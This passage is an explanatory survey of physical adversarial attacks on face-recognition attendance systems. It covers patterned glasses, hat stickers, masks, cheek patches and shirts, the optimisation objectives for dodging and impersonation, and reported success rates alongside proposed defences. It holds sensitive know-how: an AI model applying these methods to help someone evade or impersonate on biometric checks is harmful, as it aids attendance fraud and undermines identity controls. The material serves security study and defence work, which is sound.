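# Adversarial clothing against face-recognition attendance systems, and the defences proposed

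## How does a face-recognition attendance system decide who is present?

A face-recognition attendance system records who is at work, in class or in a meeting by comparing camera images with stored images of the people on its list. Employers and schools use such systems in place of signature sheets, PINs and radio-tag cards, which one person can use on behalf of another. But specially computed patterns on glasses, hats, masks or stickers can make a face recogniser report the wrong person, or nobody. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers on such physical attacks, the earliest from 2016.

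Researchers have proposed many defences. One, Highly Confident Near Neighbor (HCNN) classification, replaces the incoming image with a similar one that the model classifies with higher confidence. Another, attribution-based causal analysis, masks the pixels that contributed most to a decision and checks whether the decision changes. Nobody appears to have published a test of either against patterned clothing on an attendance system. Any judgement about them therefore depends on how the system works, especially which pixels reach the recogniser.

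### From the camera frame to the face crop

*Employee Attendance System Based on Face Recognition and Liveness Detection Using MagFace* (Idris, Wijaya and Wirayuda, February 2026) describes a system that lets employees check in by phone. When an employee opens the attendance function, the camera takes a picture. One neural network classifies whether the picture shows a live person. If it does, a second network turns the face into a list of numbers, which the software compares with the lists for registered employees. If it finds a close enough match, it records the employee's attendance in a database with the time, place and recognition status. If either check fails, the app prompts the employee to take another picture. A check-in took about 1.5 seconds on average.

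Recognition works only if the picture falls within limits on pose, lighting, blur, resolution and occlusion. Grother (2026) calls these limits the "capture envelope" in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Outside the envelope, a system can mistake one person for another as well as miss people. Grother shows that false matches become more frequent as the head turns away from the camera, and that very small images of different people score as if they were the same person. He advises keeping anomalous inputs out of neural networks, and a face with a computed pattern deliberately placed across it is one such input.

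Next the software has to find the faces in the picture, usually one on a phone but perhaps twenty in a classroom. Trivedi, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Classroom Attendance*, use YOLOv8n, a small detection network that they trained on classroom pictures. It found 88.6% of the faces in their test. They accept this because the camera takes several frames over a period, and a student missed in one may be detected in another.

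The system next aligns and crops the face. In both designs, a detector called RetinaFace marks the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software rotates, shifts and scales the picture so that these five points fall on fixed positions, then cuts out a square of 112 by 112 pixels. The crowd-monitoring system in *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026) uses the same points and crop size, so the format is not specific to attendance systems.

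The recogniser receives only those 12,544 pixels, which cover the face from roughly the forehead to the chin, with a little background at the edges. The square includes glasses, a face mask or a sticker on the cheek, but only the part of a hat that comes down over the forehead. It leaves out a shirt, apart perhaps from a bit of collar in the lower corners. The detector works on the whole frame, so a pattern on a shirt can affect recognition only indirectly, by disturbing the search for faces or by giving the detector a second face to crop.

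### Comparison with the gallery

A recognition network converts the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that places images of one person close together and images of different people far apart. Idris and colleagues use MagFace, a 2021 network whose embeddings have 512 numbers and also reflect image quality. The gallery is the set of stored embeddings for everyone enrolled. Each embedding takes up only about two kilobytes in *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system built on ArcFace, a similar network.

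The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a new embedding x and a stored embedding y it is

S(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

the product of the two lists, number by number and summed, divided by their lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1. It depends only on the angle between the two embeddings, and a value near 1 means that they point in almost the same direction.

How the software uses this value depends on the task. In one-to-one verification, a person first claims an identity, for instance with a staff number, and the system compares the face only with the record for that identity. In one-to-many identification, the person claims no identity, so the system searches the gallery. Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Peepers & Pixels* that this search usually consists of many one-to-one comparisons, after which the system ranks the scores.

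Identification can be closed-set or open-set. A closed-set system assumes that everyone before the camera is enrolled, so it always returns the nearest gallery entry. Trivedi and colleagues test recognition this way. They average each student's embeddings into one gallery entry and assign every test face to the nearest of 100 students. Their best models identified the right student in 399 of 400 test images (99.75%). They describe no threshold for rejecting unknown faces, so a visitor would be identified as whichever student she most resembled.

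An open-set system can also decide that a face belongs to nobody enrolled. Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, treat open-set identification as the general case, since the system can wrongly accept a stranger and wrongly reject an enrolled person. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) tests a classifier for this decision, which judges whether the top-ranked person is the one in the picture. It finds high accuracy on mug shots but markedly lower accuracy on degraded images.

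Under the common open-set rule, the system selects the nearest gallery entry if its similarity reaches the match threshold, and otherwise records no match. Police investigators usually review a list of candidates, but an attendance system normally acts on the rule without a human reviewer, which Grother calls "lights out".

In this example, the gallery holds three people and the threshold is 0.40. The numbers are invented, but the threshold is realistic because the robot in *Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (2026) uses the same value to separate known from unknown visitors. Ana stands in front of the camera each time.

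| What Ana wears | Similarity to Ana | Similarity to Ben | Similarity to Chen | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.18 | Ana |
| A pattern that lowers her own score | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.19 | No match |
| A pattern that also raises Ben's score | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.20 | Ben |
| A weaker version of that pattern | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | Ana |

The second row shows dodging, in which the system fails to recognise the wearer. The third shows impersonation, in which the system takes the wearer for a chosen other person. In the fourth row, Ben's similarity is above the threshold, but the attack fails because Ana's is higher. A similarity of 0.46 would have been enough if Ana had claimed to be Ben in a one-to-one check. Under the closed-set rule, the system would still name Ana in the second row, because her similarity of 0.31 is the highest of the three. A pattern would have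 to lower it below 0.24 to make the record wrong.

The classroom system in *Integrating Attendance Tracking and Emotion Detection for Enhanced Student Engagement* (2026) marks a student present at the first recognition, stores the time and blocks duplicate entries for the rest of the session. Under such a rule, Ana's match score must stay below the threshold in every frame for her to avoid being recognised, whereas one frame that matches Ben above the threshold is enough to mark Ben present.

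### Thresholds, errors and the size of the gallery

The owner of the system sets the threshold. Raising it lowers the false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, but increases the false non-match rate (FNMR), the share of comparisons of a person with their own record that it wrongly rejects. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Contamination at the Operating Point*: score a large number of pairs of different people, find the lowest threshold at which the share of accepted pairs stays within a target such as one in a million, and measure the FNMR at that threshold.

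A threshold is meaningful only for a particular model and dataset. *City Sentinel* uses 0.35 and *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* uses 0.72, although both rely on ArcFace embeddings. Even with one model, Dai and colleagues needed a threshold of about 0.20 for a false match rate of one in 10,000. For one in a million, they needed 0.34 on a test set full of people the model had seen in training, and 0.53 after removing those people. Removing them also raised the false non-match rate at the stricter target from 1.38% to 19.14%. Most staff and pupils are not among the celebrities whose pictures fill the training sets, so the results after the removal are probably the better guide to an office or a school. An owner who copies a threshold from a benchmark may end up with a laxer system than intended, which an impersonator could enter with a smaller change in similarity.

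The gallery multiplies the risk. If a search consists of N comparisons, each with the same FMR and independent of the others, the chance that a stranger matches at least one enrolled person is

1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

With an FMR of 0.0001 and 1,000 people, a stranger has about a 9.5% chance of matching somebody. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives the formula for this and an approximation, N × FMR, that works when the result is small. To bring the chance down to 1%, the owner would need an FMR of about one in 100,000. For the employee system described above, Idris and colleagues report a much higher false acceptance rate, 4.64%, from 310 embeddings of 21 employees. They do not specify whether one "impostor attempt" is a single comparison or a whole search. If it is a single comparison, the formula gives a stranger a 63% chance of matching one of the 21.

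The formula is only a rough guide. NIST notes that a significant minority of search algorithms do not work by separate comparisons, and some adjust their scores so that gallery size makes no difference. The comparisons are also not independent, because some faces resemble many others. Dai and colleagues found that the 15.6 million comparisons between different people in a standard benchmark carried only as much information as 2.7 million independent ones, at an FMR of one in a million. This correlation should lower the chance of a false match for the average stranger and concentrate the errors on people with common-looking faces.

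The make-up of the gallery can have the opposite effect. Grother reports that, for one algorithm at one fixed threshold, the false match rate (FMR) among young men from the same region ranged from about one in 24,000 to about one in 1,550, depending on the region. Pupils in a school class are about the same age and often share a background, so an average FMR may understate the errors among them. Larger galleries also contain closer lookalikes. Research reviewed in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) found that the scores of wrong people rise with gallery size, while those of the right person hardly change. An attacker willing to pass as anyone on the list therefore has an easier task in a large organisation.

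### Deliberate errors, and the check for a live face

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In a digital attack, the attacker adds a small change δ to every pixel of an image x after the camera has captured it, so the model receives x + δ. A person at an attendance terminal normally cannot access the captured image, so she can only change what the camera sees. Her alteration has to survive printing, lighting, movement and cropping.

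For this reason, physical attacks mostly use an adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to one region that the attacker has optimised to change the model's output. Wang and colleagues write the altered image as (1 − M) · x + M · p, where x is the original image, p is the pattern, and M is a mask that equals 1 where the pattern covers the image and 0 elsewhere. In the 112-by-112 crop, patterned glasses set M to 1 across the eyes, but a shirt outside the crop leaves M at 0 everywhere, so the recogniser receives the unaltered face.

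How the attacker computes the pattern p depends on her access to the model. In a white-box attack, she has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, and can calculate how each change to the pattern affects the similarity. In a black-box attack, she can at most submit images and observe the results, so she often designs the pattern on a substitute model and hopes it transfers to the target. In practice, attendance systems fall between these cases because their builders tend to use published networks such as MagFace or ArcFace. An outsider may therefore have a closely related model without access to the terminal.

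Presentation attack detection (PAD), which product descriptions often call liveness detection, checks that the camera is seeing a live face rather than a print, a screen or a mask. Idris and colleagues trained a small network for this on live faces, printed photographs and replayed images. It let through 6% of the fakes, but the test had only 55 images, so that means about three errors at most, and they call the module a baseline prototype. *An Efficient Online Attendance Monitoring System Using FaceNet-Based Facial Recognition Technology* (Vengaimarbhan, Gobi Krishnaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for blinks, head movements and fleeting expressions in short video clips from online classes, but gives no error rate for it. Trivedi and colleagues describe no liveness check. Grother counts both impersonation and evasion as presentation attacks, but these checks target fake faces. Ana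 still blinks and turns her head when she wears patterned glasses, so there is no evident reason a blink test would stop her.

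## How can a printed pattern change the identity that the system reports?

A pattern inside the face crop changes the embedding the network computes. An attacker chooses a region she can cover, such as the front of a pair of glasses, and uses a computer to search for pixel values there that move the embedding where she wants it. During the search, a recognition network, either the target or a substitute, scores each candidate pattern.

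### The two objectives

Let f be the network, x a photograph of the attacker, p the pattern, and A(x, p) the photograph with the pattern laid over the chosen region. Let e be her own stored embedding, and t that of the person she wants to pass as. For dodging, she looks for the pattern that achieves

min over p of S(f(A(x, p)), e),

where S is cosine similarity. For impersonation, she looks for the pattern that achieves

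max over p of S(f(A(x, p)), t).

Whether she succeeds then depends on the match threshold and the other records in the gallery, as in Ana's example.

With white-box access, a computer can use the gradient to adjust every pixel of the pattern slightly in the direction that helps the attack, then recalculate and repeat. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) designed printed eyeglass frames this way in *Accessorize to a Crime*, and 300 rounds took about 4.4 hours on a laptop. They attacked a classifier that assigns a probability to each person on a fixed list and stores no embeddings. They therefore lowered the wearer's probability or raised that of the person being impersonated, but the search is otherwise the same as for a system that compares embeddings.

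### Why a small region is enough

The frames covered about 6.5% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. This gives the attacker about 3,300 pixels, or 9,800 colour values, to set freely.

Each unit in a neural network adds up many weighted inputs, so small changes can accumulate. Suppose a unit sums 3,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.001 or −0.001. If every pixel changes by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 0.9. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.016. A real network passes such sums through many layers with non-linear steps between them, but the example shows why a computed pattern can change the output far more than a random one of the same size. The pattern can also affect every part of the embedding, because the network computes all 512 numbers from the whole crop.

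The pattern's position on the face also affects how well it works. In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) let the computer move a sticker around the upper part of a face while it optimised the pattern. The sticker always moved down towards the eyes, and the finished patterns resembled raised eyebrows. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trimmed a forehead patch from different sides. Removing the strip just above the eyebrows nearly eliminated the effect, while removing the top made little difference.

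Printed patterns seem to work partly by putting false facial features where the network normally finds real ones. A comparison in *Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues, 2021) suggests how large this effect is. The recogniser identified people in 53% of video frames when they wore a plain blue face mask, in about 30% when the mask showed the lower half of a stranger's face, and in about 5% when it carried a computed pattern.

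### From the file to the camera

A pattern that works in an image file may fail on a person. When Sharif and colleagues altered the whole face digitally, every attack succeeded with an average change of 1.7 units per pixel. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 units, enough to hide such small changes. A patch avoids this problem by making large changes in a small area, but it still has to work when the head turns, the light changes, the material bends or the glasses slip.

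The main remedy is to average over these variations during the search. In each round, the computer applies random shifts, rotations and changes of brightness to the pattern, and keeps the adjustments that help on average. Researchers call this Expectation Over Transformation. Together with two penalties, it turns the dodging objective into

min over p of { average over x and θ of S(f(A_θ(x, p)), e) + λ · TV(p) + κ · NPS(p) }.

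Here θ stands for the random transformation, x ranges over several photographs, and λ and κ set the weight of the penalties.

TV is total variation, which is large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply:

TV(p) = Σ √((p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})²).

Cameras blur abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, so they capture smooth patterns more accurately. For each pixel, the non-printability score (NPS) multiplies together the distances from that pixel's colour to each colour the printer can produce. The product is zero if the colour is printable and grows as the colour moves away from the printable range.

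Worn objects bend in ways that simple shifts and rotations do not capture, so Komkov and Petiushko simulated a sticker curving around a hat and tilting with it. Zolfi and colleagues reconstructed each face in three dimensions and laid a mask over it. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes later methods that also model colour fringes from the lens, or render the whole head under different lights and from different viewpoints.

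The colour penalty may matter less than the averaging. Komkov and Petiushko dropped it because it made no difference in their experiments. Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019), in *On adversarial patches*, avoided the need for it by printing in shades of grey. Kaznacheev and colleagues found that grey patterns succeeded more often than coloured ones (80.7% against 70.1%) even in a purely digital test, so an attacker may lose nothing by leaving out colour.

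### Glasses and stickers

In the physical test in *Accessorize to a Crime*, three of the authors wore the frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The attacks were white-box and targeted two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. In the dodging tests, the networks gave a wrong name for 80% to 100% of the images.

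The 80% came from an author who was the only person in the smaller network's training set who wore glasses. Normal-sized frames never fooled that network when he wore them, perhaps because it had learned to associate glasses with him. He succeeded only with larger frames that covered 10% of the image.

Impersonation varied much more from pair to pair. The last column of the table counts an attempt as a success only if the target's probability also exceeded a threshold. Sharif and colleagues set this threshold so that the network accepted few or no ordinary strangers.

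| People known to the network | Wearer | Target | Success | Success with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Third author | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | Second author | First author | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | First author | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | Third author | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Second author | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | First author | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

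The six success rates without a threshold average 68%, but six pairs are too few to predict the rate for another pair. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) later trained a second neural network to produce glasses that look more like real designs and tolerate changes in lighting. They report average impersonation rates of about 70% for these glasses and 31% for the earlier method. That 31% is less than half the average in the table, which suggests that these rates depend heavily on the people and conditions in the test.

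Pautov and colleagues tested the attack on ArcFace, which compares embeddings as attendance systems do. The first two authors acted as the attackers, again with white-box access. For patterned glasses, the similarity to the target was 0.648 on the photographs that the computer had used to find the pattern. It fell to 0.451 on new photographs with the pattern added digitally, and to 0.363 when the attacker wore the printed version. More than two thirds of the drop therefore occurred before printing, because the pattern was fitted too closely to the original photographs.

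The final figure was slightly higher than 0.305, the wearer's similarity to his own record. A closed-set system would have reported the target, but an open-set system with the threshold of 0.40 from the earlier example would have recorded no match. A forehead sticker gave a similar result, with a similarity of 0.391 to the target and 0.323 to the wearer's own record. A sticker on the nose did not work in physical tests, even when the researchers enlarged it.

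### Hats and face masks

The hat in *AdvHat* carried a printed rectangular sticker, and wearers pulled the hat down to their eyes, which put the pattern inside the face crop. Komkov and Petiushko tested ten people aged 5 to 36 against ArcFace, with white-box access and a separate sticker for each person. In most cases, the sticker lowered the wearer's similarity to their own record by more than 0.5, compared with the same hat without it. Nine of the ten ended with a similarity of 0.2 or less.

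The researchers give no success rate, because success depends on the threshold, and the ArcFace thresholds they cite range from 0.328 to 0.823. Nine of the ten wearers would have gone unrecognised at any of these thresholds. Four of the ten also posed with their heads tilted or turned and under different lights. The similarity stayed below 0.2 when they leaned forward, but rose as they lifted their heads and less of the sticker faced the camera. The researchers call this part of the test too small for firm conclusions.

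Zolfi and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 30 participants, and used the same pattern for everyone. Each participant walked down a corridor past a surveillance camera several times, wearing a different mask or no mask each time. The system ran ArcFace with a threshold of 0.38 and counted a person as identified if it recognised them in seven frames out of ten. It identified one of the 30 participants when they wore the patterned fabric mask, but at least 25 with each control mask, including one with random colours. The threshold allowed a false acceptance rate of 1%, which is lax, and a stricter threshold would have made it even easier to avoid recognition.

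However, the rule of seven frames in ten favoured the wearers. The system still recognised them in 5.72% of the frames in which it found a face. A classroom system that marks a student present at the first recognition could therefore have recorded many of them, unless those frames came from only a few people.

### Transfer to a network that the attacker cannot inspect

A pattern computed on a substitute network often transfers to others, plausibly because face recognisers learn from similar pictures and rely on similar features. A pattern that disturbs one of these shared features should therefore fool many networks, unlike one that exploits a peculiarity of a single network.

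Digital tests by Zolfi and colleagues fit this account. They computed a mask on a 100-layer ArcFace network and tried it on ArcFace networks of other depths. Wearers' average similarity to their own records was 0.168 on a 50-layer network and 0.282 on an 18-layer one, compared with about 0.7 without a mask. A mask computed on MagFace reduced the similarity to 0.065 on MagFace but only to 0.255 on ArcFace. Komkov and Petiushko also found that their stickers had a weaker effect on other networks.

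To improve transfer, an attacker can compute one pattern on several networks at once. With J networks, the similarity in the dodging objective becomes

(1/J) · Σ_j S(f_j(A(x, p)), e_j),

where e_j is the wearer's embedding in network j. A pattern that fools only one of them then scores badly.

Attackers can know different amounts about the system they target. The test framework *FACESEC* (2021) treats knowledge of the training data and knowledge of the architecture as separate advantages. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Deep-Learning-Based Face Recognition Systems Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023), Hwang, Lin and colleagues trained their pattern generator using a FaceNet network to measure similarity, and the system they attacked also used FaceNet. They call the attack black-box, but their results are closer to those of an attacker who has correctly guessed the target's model.

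Hwang and colleagues had ten people each wear 11 pairs of printed cardboard glasses in front of a webcam. They counted dodging as successful if the system gave the wearer the same wrong name in three consecutive images within ten seconds. Dodging succeeded in 81.77% of trials with 22 people enrolled and in 39.94% with 10 enrolled. Enrolling more people helps the attacker because the system has closer lookalikes to confuse with the wearer. The study reports no trial with plain cardboard frames, so the share of these errors that the pattern caused is unknown.

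In September 2025, Kaznacheev and colleagues described a method that doesn't use gradients. Their Gaussian Patch starts as a blank rectangle for the forehead. The computer tries random soft-edged blobs, keeps the one that lowers the similarity most, and repeats. The method needs only the network's scores, about 10,000 to 20,000 of them. An attacker could hardly collect these at an attendance terminal, because it normally displays a name or a rejection, not a score, and 10,000 check-ins at 1.5 seconds each would take more than four hours. She would instead run the search on her own copy of a public network and rely on the patch transferring to the terminal's network.

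Ten people wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera for a minute, with head movements of up to 15 degrees. ArcFace, the network used in the search, misidentified them in 63% to 72% of the frames. FaceNet, which the search had not used, did so in 92% to 99%. Patterns do not usually work better on an unseen network. In the digital controls, an unoptimised strip of another person's forehead fooled FaceNet in 68.2% of image pairs but ArcFace in only 5.7%, so much of the apparent transfer may reflect how easily FaceNet fails when something covers the forehead.

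The gallery in that test also contained thousands of people from public face collections. The gallery of a workplace with 50 employees would contain fewer lookalikes, so the patch would probably cause the system to report a wrong name less often, though it could still lower the wearer's match score below the threshold.

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, come closest to testing an outsider's attack on a real terminal. They computed patterns using ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace together, displayed them on a phone held near the mouth, and tested them on a commercial face-recognition camera whose workings they did not know. Five volunteers made 125 attempts with each method. The camera failed to report the right person in 56% of attempts with the better version of the attack, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier methods shown on the same phone. A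 black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition.

The researchers' version with the smoothness penalty achieved the 56%, compared with 48% without it, although they argue that a screen makes the penalty unnecessary because nothing has to be printed. They also tested the commercial service Face++, but report only similarity scores. The better version lowered the score to 0.755, while earlier methods lowered it to between 0.784 and 0.804. Without a threshold, it is unclear whether that difference would change a decision.

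Despite progress on transfer, recent physical attacks often still need fabrication, equipment or a new optimisation for each person, according to *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026). The phone attack avoids printing, but its server took ten minutes to an hour to compute a set of patterns for one face.

The success rates in these studies cannot be used to rank the attacks, because each team counted something different: single images, frames of a video, three consecutive errors or a whole walk down a corridor. The seven physical tests with reported wearer counts involved about 70 people in all, mostly indoors. Kaznacheev and colleagues list outdoor daylight among their test conditions, but elsewhere they say the trial was confined to controlled indoor conditions.

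A pattern designed for ordinary cameras may also fail on access-control systems, which often use near-infrared light, because its printed colours may look quite different in that light. Cohen and Sharif (2023), in *Accessorize in the Dark*, designed separate attacks for near-infrared systems because nobody knew how robust these systems were.

### Why impersonation is harder than dodging

Suppose a pattern made Ana's face resemble that of a random stranger. She would dodge recognition almost every time, since a stranger rarely matches her record. She would match Ben only as often as any stranger does, perhaps once in 10,000 attempts at a typical false match rate. A dodging pattern can move the embedding away from Ana's record in almost any direction, whereas an impersonation pattern has to bring it close to one particular record. The uncovered part of her face also keeps the embedding closer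 to her own record.

Hwang and colleagues cite two earlier attacks on FaceNet that succeeded more often at dodging than at impersonation. Projected light had a success rate of 85.7% for dodging and 32.4% for impersonation, and stickers near the eyebrows, nose and mouth had rates of 100% and 55.32%.

In their own physical test, Hwang and colleagues report a 63.85% success rate for impersonation with patterned glasses. The wearers also had a disc on their foreheads printed with an altered picture of the target's face. The system may have responded partly to that picture, and a guard would notice the disc at once. Success also depended on the target. Wearers passed as one person in 80% to 90% of attempts, and as another in 0% to 40%. Sharif and colleagues suspect that other identities sometimes lie between the wearer and the target, so the pattern shifts the system's result to a third person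 first.

Impersonation probably transfers between networks less well than evasion does. A pattern that hides Ana's features may stop two networks from recognising her, but a pattern that imitates Ben has to reproduce what each network uses to recognise him. Sharif and colleagues did impersonate four targets on Face++ in 2016, using only the service's ranked answers to guide the search, but they pasted the glasses into image files instead of wearing them. Neither the Gaussian Patch nor the phone attack attempts impersonation. *Face De-Identification* mentions a mask method intended for impersonation on commercial platforms, but *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) lists black-box impersonation as an open problem.

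Sharif and colleagues point out that a low success rate can be enough if the system allows repeated attempts. They were referring to the two pairs that succeeded in about one image in six, although neither succeeded at all with the threshold in place. Their attacker does not alter the stored records, and someone who could influence enrolment would have other options. None of these methods suits a pattern on a shirt, because the shirt is normally outside the crop.

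## Can a pattern on a shirt, away from the face, defeat face recognition?

A pattern on the chest normally cannot change the embedding, because the recogniser does not receive that part of the image. The pattern can still cause a failure by disrupting an earlier step, and fabric that reaches the face can affect the recogniser directly. Press reports often use "facial recognition" for any software that analyses people on camera, but this covers four different tasks, which a shirt affects to different degrees.

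| Task | What the software decides | What it examines | Can a chest pattern affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person detection | Where in the picture there are people | The whole frame | Yes |
| Face detection | Where in the picture there are faces | The whole frame, but mainly the faces themselves | Perhaps, indirectly |
| Face recognition | Whose face it is | The face crop | No |
| Person re-identification | Whether images from different cameras show the same person | A picture of the whole body | Yes |

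### Hiding the wearer from a person detector

A person detector draws boxes around possible people and gives each box a confidence score. The software discards every box below a set score. The chest lies near the middle of the box around a standing person, so a computed pattern there can lower the score enough for the software to discard the box.

In 2019, Simen Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, used a patch printed on cardboard to hide people from YOLOv2, an early version of the widely used YOLO family of object detectors. The World Economic Forum's *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (2019) describes the patch as a colourful picture that people can print out and hang around their necks.

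Unlike cardboard, a shirt stretches and folds. In 2020, Kaidi Xu and colleagues tracked how a shirt deformed as its wearer moved, and applied the same deformations to candidate patterns during the search. Their Adversarial T-shirt had a success rate of 57% against YOLOv2 in physical tests.

YOLOv2 dates from 2016, but at least one consumer camera has since shown a similar weakness. For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a journalist set up an Imou security camera to alert her phone whenever it detected a human. She triggered no alerts while wearing four products from Yelo Pomelo or any garment from AntiAI Clothing. A program that estimates body poses still detected her in the same clothes. The review compares wearing the garments with wearing no protection, not with wearing ordinary shirts in equally loud prints, so it cannot show how much the computed patterns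 contributed.

This matters for attendance only if the system looks for people first and then searches for faces only inside the boxes it finds. Some video systems could work this way, and one that missed Ana would never look for her face. But the phone app of Idris and colleagues starts from a picture of the employee's face, and the classroom system of Trivedi and colleagues searches the picture for faces directly. Neither design includes a person detector, so a shirt that defeats person detectors would not stop either system from finding Ana's face and logging her as usual.

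The classroom system uses a version of YOLO, so the phrase "tested on YOLO" in a product description could mislead a buyer. A YOLO network detects what it was trained to detect. The classroom version was trained to detect faces, so a shirt that fools a version trained to detect whole people may not affect it.

Even where person detection comes first, a 57% success rate may not be enough against a system that marks people present at the first recognition. Hiding from a person detector also only lets the wearer dodge recognition, and does not make the system record Ana as Ben.

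An attendance system can avoid the problem by running the face detector on the whole frame. This takes more computation, but a shirt pattern would then have to disturb the face detector itself.

### Disturbing the search for a face

The best evidence on face detection comes from patches worn on the face. In *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) stuck two printed patches, each 5 by 6 cm, on people's cheeks. To design the patches, they mapped which parts of a picture contributed most to the decisions of three public face detectors, then computed a pattern that spread this contribution across the picture so that the face no longer stood out.

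Seventeen people took part. The targets included the camera apps of four smartphones and a laptop, the photo app B612, the face-payment function of Alipay, and a surveillance camera with a temperature sensor. The researchers had no access to the internal workings of any of these systems. They report that the patches consistently hid the wearers' faces, while ten kinds of random patch did not. They also ran a separate test on two research detectors, with 200 images at each distance, and report a success rate of 97.5% at 60 cm.

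They also filmed wearers turning their heads and changing expression. The table gives the number of frames in which one detector found a face.

| Condition | Frames with a detected face | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No patches, 30 to 90 cm | 647 of 647 | 100% |
| Patches, 30 cm | 3 of 575 | 0.5% |
| Patches, 60 cm | 11 of 645 | 1.7% |
| Patches, 90 cm | 19 of 352 | 5.4% |

A person at an attendance terminal stands within this range, but a pupil in a classroom usually sits several metres from the camera. The detection rate rose with distance in these videos, which the researchers suggest is because a distant camera captures the pattern less clearly. The relationship was less regular in tests with other detectors.

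The results matter for attendance systems because the patches were also very effective against RetinaFace, which Idris and colleagues and Trivedi and colleagues use. RetinaFace was the best at finding uncovered faces among six newer detectors not used to design the patches. YOLO8Face, which builds on YOLOv8 like the classroom detector, resisted the patches somewhat in good light but not in the dark.

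None of this shows that a shirt would work. The patches worked best high on the cheeks and less well when the researchers moved them outwards or downwards. Narrowing them from 5 cm to 4 or 3 cm also weakened them quickly. If the effect fades over a few centimetres, a pattern on the chest should have little influence on whether a detector finds the face. However, a pattern close to the neck might have some effect on detectors that also use the area around a face, such as PyramidBox, one of the three that Ma and colleagues used to design the patches.

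A medical mask is a more practical way to wear the pattern. Ma and colleagues made the pattern look like an ordinary decorative print, and report only a small loss of effectiveness against one detector. A mask can count as clothing, but it covers the face, as do the patterned masks that act on the recogniser.

The check-in procedure limits what an attacker gains from any of these patches. Alipay prompted a user without patches to blink, and a user with random patches to adjust the angle of his face. When the user wore the computed patches, it reported that it had detected no face. An attendance terminal that responds this way records nobody, so Ana would get the same result by not using it. The attack is more useful against a camera that registers people as they walk past.

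The patches also failed against Face ID, the iPhone's unlocking system, although they worked against the camera app on the same phone. Face ID projects infrared dots to measure the shape of the face, and a flat print does not change that shape much. The patches blocked face unlocking on the other three phones, which relied on an ordinary camera.

Clothing can also make the detector find too many faces. The artist Adam Harvey designed fabric printed with patterns that software mistakes for faces. According to ITPro's *Artist creates anti-surveillance clothing*, he wanted to overload the algorithms by changing what appears around the real face instead of the face itself. The German label Urban Privacy takes a similar approach, and its co-founder claims in Ynetnews' *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* that recognition systems "freak out when they see multiple faces at once".

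Faces printed on a shirt are unlikely to defeat a classroom system, which has to find twenty or more faces in one picture. They would give it more crops to process, but the wearer's own face would still be among them. A terminal designed for one person at a time might stop the check-in or select the wrong face, depending on its rules. The system may also match a realistic printed face to an enrolled person.

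### Hoods, scarves and collars

Once fabric covers part of the face, it enters the crop and can act like any other patch. A hood pulled down to the eyebrows covers much the same area as the forehead stickers and hats that worked in physical tests, and a scarf pulled over the nose covers the same area as the patterned masks of Zolfi and colleagues. These similarities suggest that patterned hoods and scarves could work, but only tests could confirm this. A scarf folds and slips more than a fitted mask, so its pattern may move out of the position it was designed for.

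A collar that ends below the chin barely appears in the face crop, so it would probably have little effect. A high collar pulled up over the mouth is more like a mask, because it hides features that the recogniser uses, even without a pattern.

*Adversarial Camouflage* gives some idea of how simple patterns perform inside the crop. It uses stripes or chevrons, which would be easy to print on fabric, although the researchers designed them as face paint. In a simulation, they blended the patterns into photographs and measured how often different networks still recognised the person. Chevrons in a restricted set of colours, computed on a FaceNet network, cut its accuracy to 3.7%. The same chevrons left accuracy at 70.8% on TransFace, which uses the newer transformer architecture, and at 83.1% on IResNet50, a type of network common in ArcFace systems.

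The researchers then took 1,120 photographs in a trial with 20 people and found a smaller effect than in the simulation. The painted patterns also covered larger areas of the face than the edge of a hood would. A hood or scarf with a similar design might therefore defeat FaceNet but do little against the network in a different attendance system.

*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* tests one method on both bodies and faces. A neural network generates a patch in a single step from a picture of the wearer and, for impersonation, one of the target. The researchers pasted the patches into image files at random positions, so the following results are digital.

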